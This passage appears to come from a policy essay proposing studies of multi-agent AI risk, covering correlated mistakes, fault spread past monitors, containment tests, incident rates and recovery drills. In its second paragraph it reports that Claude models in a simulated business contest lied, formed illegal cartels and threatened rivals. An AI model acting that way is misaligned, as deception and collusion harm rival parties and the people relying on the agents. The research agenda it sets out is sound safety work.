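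Some of the apparent progress came from agents avoiding interaction. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted largely because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model tested that shared files widely and still got most of its changes accepted. Judged only by the number of conflicts, the earlier two models would have seemed to have learned to cooperate. Studies of trends therefore need to report how much the agents in each model generation interacted, as incident records should.

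Other trends support the proponents. More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, and Anderson expects the pressures towards ambitious groups to strengthen as agents improve. But a trend can depend on training as well as capability. In a simulated business contest, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to business-specific training and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared from Opus 4.8 when Anthropic left this training out. If one training choice can create or remove a harmful behaviour, two or three generations of models are too few to establish a trend.

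The evidence would be more convincing if researchers ran the same studies on at least four or five generations of models from several developers, using fixed tasks, some of them too hard for any current model to do well. Researchers should also measure how quickly defenders improve. If agents learn to spread faults twice as fast while monitors learn to stop them four times as fast, the danger may fall even though the agents look more alarming when considered without the monitors.

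### Who could run the studies

Outside researchers could run the study of correlated actions now, because it needs only paid access to several developers' models and a good set of test situations. A university group could do a small version, and a government body such as AISI could do a larger one, testing the models with and without the developers' safeguards. The study of how faults spread is harder, because the faults should come from real logs. A developer could supply logs with customers' details removed, or let an outside evaluator choose the faults at the developer's offices.

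Only developers and the companies that run large marketplaces or agent platforms have the data to calculate an incident rate. None has much reason to be the only one to publish an unflattering rate, so several would have to report together, or a regulator or insurer would have to require it. In its September memo, the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends standard identifiers for agents and mechanisms for reporting incidents early. Identifiers would also let a marketplace count how often agents from different developers interact, which is the denominator for the rate.

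Organisations that already run large groups of agents, as Microsoft does on its internal platform, are best placed to test containment. Since they would be testing their own safeguards, someone else should choose the faults and count the escapes. The memo also calls for test environments in which agents interact with other systems. A shared environment could let several developers take part without exposing their customers.

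The hospitals, banks and suppliers that use the agents would have to run the recovery drills, ideally some of them jointly. Drills disrupt normal work, so few organisations will volunteer to run 60. The memo suggests using insurance and procurement standards to encourage responsible behaviour, and either could cover some of the cost. An insurer could charge less to companies that run drills and share the results, including the failures. Sixty companies could then produce the evidence by running one drill each, although their recovery times would be less comparable than those from a single company.
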